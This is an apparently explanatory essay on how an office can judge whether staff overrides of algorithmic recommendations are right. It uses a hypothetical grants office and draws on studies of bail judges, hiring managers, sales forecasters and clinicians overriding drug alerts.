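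The grants office could also put the misleading information in the recommendation itself. It might create a fictional application that includes an employer's letter saying the applicant's job has ended, and have the software recommend refusal because of her old salary. A reviewer who approves the grant and cites the letter has read the file. One who approves it but gives only "professional judgement" as the reason has probably made the right decision but left a poor record. One who accepts the refusal has missed the letter or chosen not to deal with it.

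Ten such cases per reviewer would add 200 to the office's 10,000 a year, or 2%. If the office follows up with anyone who catches fewer than seven, it has about a 1% chance of wrongly singling out a reviewer who catches 90% of such errors on average, and an 83% chance of identifying one who catches only half. These probabilities assume that the cases are equally difficult and that reviewers can't recognise them.

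Test cases can expose careless acceptances that no check of override reasons would find, but they can't show whether a reviewer's reasons in real cases are true. They also take time away from real applicants, and reviewers may resent them or start to suspect every unusual file. The office should tell reviewers in advance that it uses test cases, make sure no real applicant's grant depends on one, and explain the answer to anyone who gets it wrong. It should also include cases in which the recommendation is right, because otherwise reviewers could learn to pass by overriding every odd-looking case.

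## Are people who override often usually wrong?

Suppose two reviewers at the grants office, Ruth and Tom, each see 500 recommendations a year. Ruth overrides 100 of them and is right in 70, so she prevents 40 more errors than she causes. Tom overrides 20 and is right in 6, so he causes 8 more errors than he prevents. The office average is 50 overrides, and a rule that requires a review for anyone with more than 80 would apply to Ruth but not Tom.

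Counting unexplained overrides doesn't solve this. If both reviewers leave the reason blank on one override in ten, Ruth has ten blanks and Tom has two. A rule based on the share of blanks would treat them alike, even though Ruth's overrides help the office and Tom's harm it.

The net effect of a reviewer's overrides is:

**Errors prevented − errors caused = overrides × (2 × share right − 1)**

Overrides help on balance only if more than half of them are right. Overriding more often increases the net benefit or harm. If Tom overrode 100 recommendations with the same accuracy, he would cause 40 more errors than he prevented. An office therefore has good reason to check frequent overriders first, but frequency alone doesn't show that they are usually wrong.

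Frequent overrides are stronger evidence of mistakes when the system is known to be accurate, because an override can be right only if the recommendation was wrong. If the model had been wrong in only 25 of Ruth's 500 cases, at least 75 of her 100 overrides would have been mistakes. Tasche's limit on overrides of bank ratings uses the same reasoning. But an office rarely knows how often its model is wrong in one reviewer's cases, and Ruth's 70 correct overrides mean the model was wrong in at least 14% of her cases.

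### Why the quality of overrides is hard to measure

In practice, nobody knows that Ruth was right 70 times, because the office seldom learns whether the applicants she refused were eligible. Suppose her overrides and Tom's divide like this:

| | Refusals turned into approvals | Of these, right | Approvals turned into refusals | Of these, right (unknown to the office) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 75 | 57 | 25 | 13 |
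| Tom | 4 | 3 | 16 | 3 |

Each reviewer is right in about three-quarters of the overrides that the office can check. Depending on the overrides it can't check, Ruth's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 82%, and Tom's from 15% to 95%.

Bail decisions have the same gap, because no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The researchers first assumed the best about every defendant the judges had detained, and then the worst. The share of judges who did worse than the city's algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

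They got a much narrower answer because the court's shift system assigned judges to defendants more or less at random. The grants office could use the same method if its software assigned applications to reviewers at random. Suppose one reviewer approves nearly everyone, and 12% of those applicants are ineligible. With random assignment, about 12% of every reviewer's applicants should be ineligible. A stricter reviewer approves only 80% of his applicants, and 12% of those are also ineligible. About 12% of the people he refused must then be ineligible too, so he would have done as well by refusing people at random.

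To compare the strict reviewer with the model, the office would take the 80% of applicants that the model rates safest and use the lenient reviewer's results to estimate how many of them are ineligible. If the figure is 9%, the model does better than the strict reviewer by three percentage points while approving just as many people. Some reviewers override only because they are more generous or stricter than the system's designers, so the approval rate must be kept the same to separate that tendency from how well they judge individual cases.

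Angelova and colleagues had no judge who released everyone, so they used the trend across all the judges to estimate what would happen if one did. Their method fails if an office sends its hardest cases to its best people. It also needs a great many cases per person. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to assess any one judge reliably. The grants office, with 500 cases per reviewer, could use the method to learn about its reviewers as a group but not to decide whether Tom needs retraining.

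A blind second review is more practical for judging individuals. A second reader gets the application file without the recommendation, the first decision or the reviewer's name, and decides the case. The office should mix in cases where the reviewer accepted the recommendation, so that the reader can't assume every file was disputed. Suppose the second reader always decides correctly. Reading all 20 of Tom's overrides would then show that he was right in six. In a random sample of 20 of Ruth's, the reader would have only about a 3% chance of finding ten or fewer correct.

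The obvious weakness is that the reader's opinion replaces the missing outcome, although experts can at least agree with one another. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts that clinicians had overridden. In the studies that measured agreement between the people judging the overrides, the kappa score was between 0.79 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But people who apply the same criteria can make the same mistakes.

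### Do frequent overriders decide worse?

The bail study strongly supports the suspicion that most people override badly. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as a defendant's age, record and current charges, then recommends release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, and more than half of its recommendations to detain. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate, and an estimated 69% did worse than chance. On average, the judges' discretion raised the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% in the journal version.

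However, the judges' override rates did not predict which of them were good at overriding. The 10% or so who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores and records. A study of 62 judges could miss a weak relationship, but a strong one would probably have shown up. The differences in skill also persisted, as judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second.

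The difference between the two groups seems to have come from how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. The weaker judges were less likely than the stronger judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a particularly good predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. They also reacted to irrelevant news. After some other defendant who was out on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed.

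An auditor would therefore learn more from repeatedly finding "out-of-state address" among a judge's recorded reasons than from counting the judge's overrides. This assumes that judges record the facts that influenced them, but a judge swayed by the previous day's news may not realise it.

Angelova and colleagues measured judges against the only goal the law allows them at this stage, which is to prevent misconduct while releasing most people. A judge with a different goal could therefore look unskilled. The researchers got similar results when they gave serious crimes more weight and when they examined defendants of different races and ages separately, so different goals are unlikely to explain much of the gap.

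Hiring managers who often override recommendations seem to make worse hires. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test, and an algorithm built from earlier workers' answers and performance rated them green (best), yellow or red (worst). Managers could still hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while another with a better rating went unhired.

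The data cover 445 managers and about 91,000 hires after the firms introduced the test. Managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired people who stayed 6 to 7% less time, even after the researchers allowed for location and, in the fullest analysis, applicant quality. The median worker who left had stayed 99 days, so the difference is about a week. That matters to a firm that trains thousands of people, but it is far too small to show that a particular manager's exceptions are mostly wrong.

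Hoffman and colleagues got around part of the missing-outcome problem by studying applicants whom a manager had passed over but who were hired in a later month. They compared how long these applicants stayed with how long the exceptions stayed. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than reds hired ahead of them. The gap between passed-over greens and yellows hired as exceptions was only 4% and could easily be due to chance.

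The biggest gap in the hiring data is that they don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one turned down an offer would look like an overrider. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes this explanation less likely. They also checked whether managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity. In the firms that measured hourly output, managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive workers.

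Evidence from sales forecasting, where statistical methods produce the recommendations, suggests that the kind of override can be more informative than the number. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* analyses more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain. Staff at a food manufacturer changed 91% of their software's forecasts, the highest share of the four, while staff at a retailer changed about 8%. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) reports that adjustments improved average accuracy at three of the companies, including the food manufacturer, but not at the retailer. Because this evidence compares companies, it can't show whether individuals who adjust more are better or worse at it.

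Large adjustments usually helped because staff tended to risk them only when they had good information, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Direction mattered even more than size. At the three companies other than the retailer, more than a third of the upward adjustments moved the forecast the wrong way, which the researchers attributed to optimism. All the adjustments together reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points, but the downward ones alone would have reduced it by more than 20. The grants office should likewise check overrides that approve separately from overrides that refuse, since a reviewer may be good at one and poor at the other.

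More recent experiments show that people can also override an AI when they know it is probably right. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants received advice from an AI they knew was right 85% of the time. When they had a reason to care how they looked to others, they followed the advice 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2%. A drop that large implies that the answers they substituted for the AI's were right only about a quarter of the time. Participants had little opportunity to learn or to gain from extra effort, so an experienced caseworker with a file to read should do better. But the result suggests that some reviewers may override to look expert, particularly if colleagues can see their decisions.

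### When the overrides point to a fault in the system

If many people override the same kind of recommendation, the recommendation itself may be wrong. The clearest example is Allegheny County, where a software fault made the database wrongly return zeros for some facts about families. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff rejected mistaken flags more often than correct ones. A screener who received mostly mistaken flags would therefore have overridden more often than a colleague with the same judgement, and a rule based on override frequency might have singled out that screener for noticing the errors.

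When the fault hid a mandatory flag, screeners investigated about as often as when the flag appeared, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. They had learned the job before the county introduced the tool, so people who have only ever worked with a score might not do as well.

In a later, more detailed analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues found a slight tendency to follow the tool's mistakes in cases where closing the report needed a supervisor's approval. The extra step may have prevented some overrides that the county needed. They also cite a study of Maryland judges who received guideline recommendations containing clerical errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high but went along with ones that were too low for violent offences. An office that looks for faults only where overrides are common will miss the errors that its staff accept.

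Drug alerts, which come from fixed rules, show how much the quality of overrides depends on the recommendation. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The review's ranges for particular alerts don't all match its own table (for drug interactions, it gives a maximum of 95%, but the table's highest figure is 84%), so single studies are a safer guide. In one of them, by Nanji and colleagues, 92% of overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate, compared with 12% each for drug interaction and kidney function alerts.

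With differences that large, a doctor's record depends heavily on which alerts the doctor receives. A doctor who sees mostly allergy alerts will look more careful than one who treats kidney patients. Poly and colleagues conclude that hospitals should start by revising the alerts that clinicians are usually right to override, such as those for allergies and duplicate drugs. In the two Saudi hospitals, pharmacists judged 79.5% of sampled overrides appropriate, which also supports starting with the alerts.

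Sometimes the system predicts a different quantity from the one staff need to estimate. At the retailer in the forecasting study, upward adjustments seemed to double the average error when judged against sales, from 32% to 65%. But the staff were estimating how much stock would cover almost any level of demand, while the software was estimating the most likely sales. Retraining individual forecasters would not have fixed the retailer's problem, which was that nobody had defined what the adjusted figures meant or checked whether they led to too much stock.

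Newer proposals for AI systems would collect overrides partly to find such faults. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes software that records whether a reviewer changed only the AI's explanation or also its decision. If reviewers at an insurer keep rewriting explanations that involve one policy clause, the AI may need a better template. If they keep reversing its decisions on that clause, the policy may be ambiguous or the AI may lack information about the case.

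*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes training clinical AI on overrides and criticises earlier work for treating them as something to audit or suppress. But a model trained on all the overrides by the 62 judges in the bail study would learn mostly from people who did worse than the algorithm, so its developers would first need to find out which overrides were right.

### Whom to alert

When a reviewer has a high override count, someone should first check what kinds of cases the reviewer had. Reviewers overrode 60% of the refusals that the grants model recommended for self-employed people with failed businesses. Suppose Ruth handles 100 of these cases and 400 others. If she overrides 60 of the 100 and the usual 10% of the rest, she reaches 100 overrides even though she overrides each kind of case no more often than her colleagues do. Her total is a reason to contact the system's owner.

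Other patterns are harder to interpret, and the first person to look may have to pass the matter on:

| Pattern | Who looks first | When to pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| Several reviewers override the same kind of case | The system's owner | To whoever trains reviewers, if a blind review finds most of the overrides wrong |
| Overrides rise after a software update | The system's owner | To the quality officer, if only one reviewer's overrides rose |
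| One reviewer overrides far more than colleagues with similar cases | The quality officer | To the owner, if a blind review finds most of the overrides right |
| A specialist overrides often, and nobody else handles those cases | Both | To whichever of them the blind review points to |

Escalation by person is meant to catch the third pattern, a lone frequent overrider, but that pattern is still ambiguous. The reviewer may be careless, or may be the only person who reads the files. The bail study suggests that an office should expect more careless overriders than careful ones, but a few judges did better than the algorithm, and reviewers like them are the ones the office should most avoid discouraging. That is another reason for the quality officer to read the files before the manager speaks to the reviewer.

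None of these patterns would lead the office to Tom, who rarely overrides but is usually wrong when he does. To find him, the office has to sample everyone's overrides. A blind reader could check ten from each of the 20 reviewers in about 33 hours, at ten minutes a file. If the reader judged every file correctly and the office followed up on anyone with four or fewer correct overrides, it would have a 93% chance of flagging Tom and about a 4% chance of flagging Ruth. This would take longer than an automatic count, but it would measure whether the overrides were right.

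### Are unexplained overrides worse than explained ones?

Even if frequency is a poor guide to whether overrides are wrong, these studies don't show whether a missing reason is a good one. A reviewer who can't explain an override may not have had a reason, but the drug-alert records include many blanks for which the patient's file contained a plausible reason. The bail, hiring and child-welfare studies did not compare explained overrides with unexplained ones. In the forecasting study's survey, 69% of companies claimed to record why they adjusted forecasts, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively, so that study can't settle the question either.

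The grants office has the records to find out. By the strict definition, 450 of its 1,000 overrides are unexplained and 550 are explained. It could draw 350 at random from each group, remove the recommendations, names and reasons, and have two readers decide each case separately. The reasons must be removed because a well-written one could persuade a reader that a bad decision was sound. If 70% of the overrides in one group were correct and 60% in the other, the office would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each reader would need about 117 hours to decide the 700 cases.

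Simply comparing explained and unexplained overrides could still mislead. In the earlier example, reviewers left the reason blank in 60 of 200 urgent overrides and 40 of 800 ordinary ones. If urgent overrides are right 50% of the time and ordinary ones 70%, whether or not anyone explains them, the 100 unexplained overrides would be right 58% of the time and the 900 explained ones about 67%. The unexplained overrides would look worse only because a larger share of them were urgent. The office should therefore compare urgent cases with urgent cases and, where there are enough, each reviewer's explained overrides with the same reviewer's unexplained ones.

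Escalation by person also assumes that people who leave many overrides unexplained decide worse than people who leave few. Twenty reviewers are too few to test this unless the link is very strong. Researchers would need about 85 reviewers to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3, even if they knew each reviewer's accuracy exactly. Several offices would therefore have to pool their records.

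The files should come from before the office starts escalating overrides with the reason left blank. Once reviewers know that leaving it blank can lead to a review, the careless ones will start typing something, and the remaining blanks may come mainly from people who were busy.
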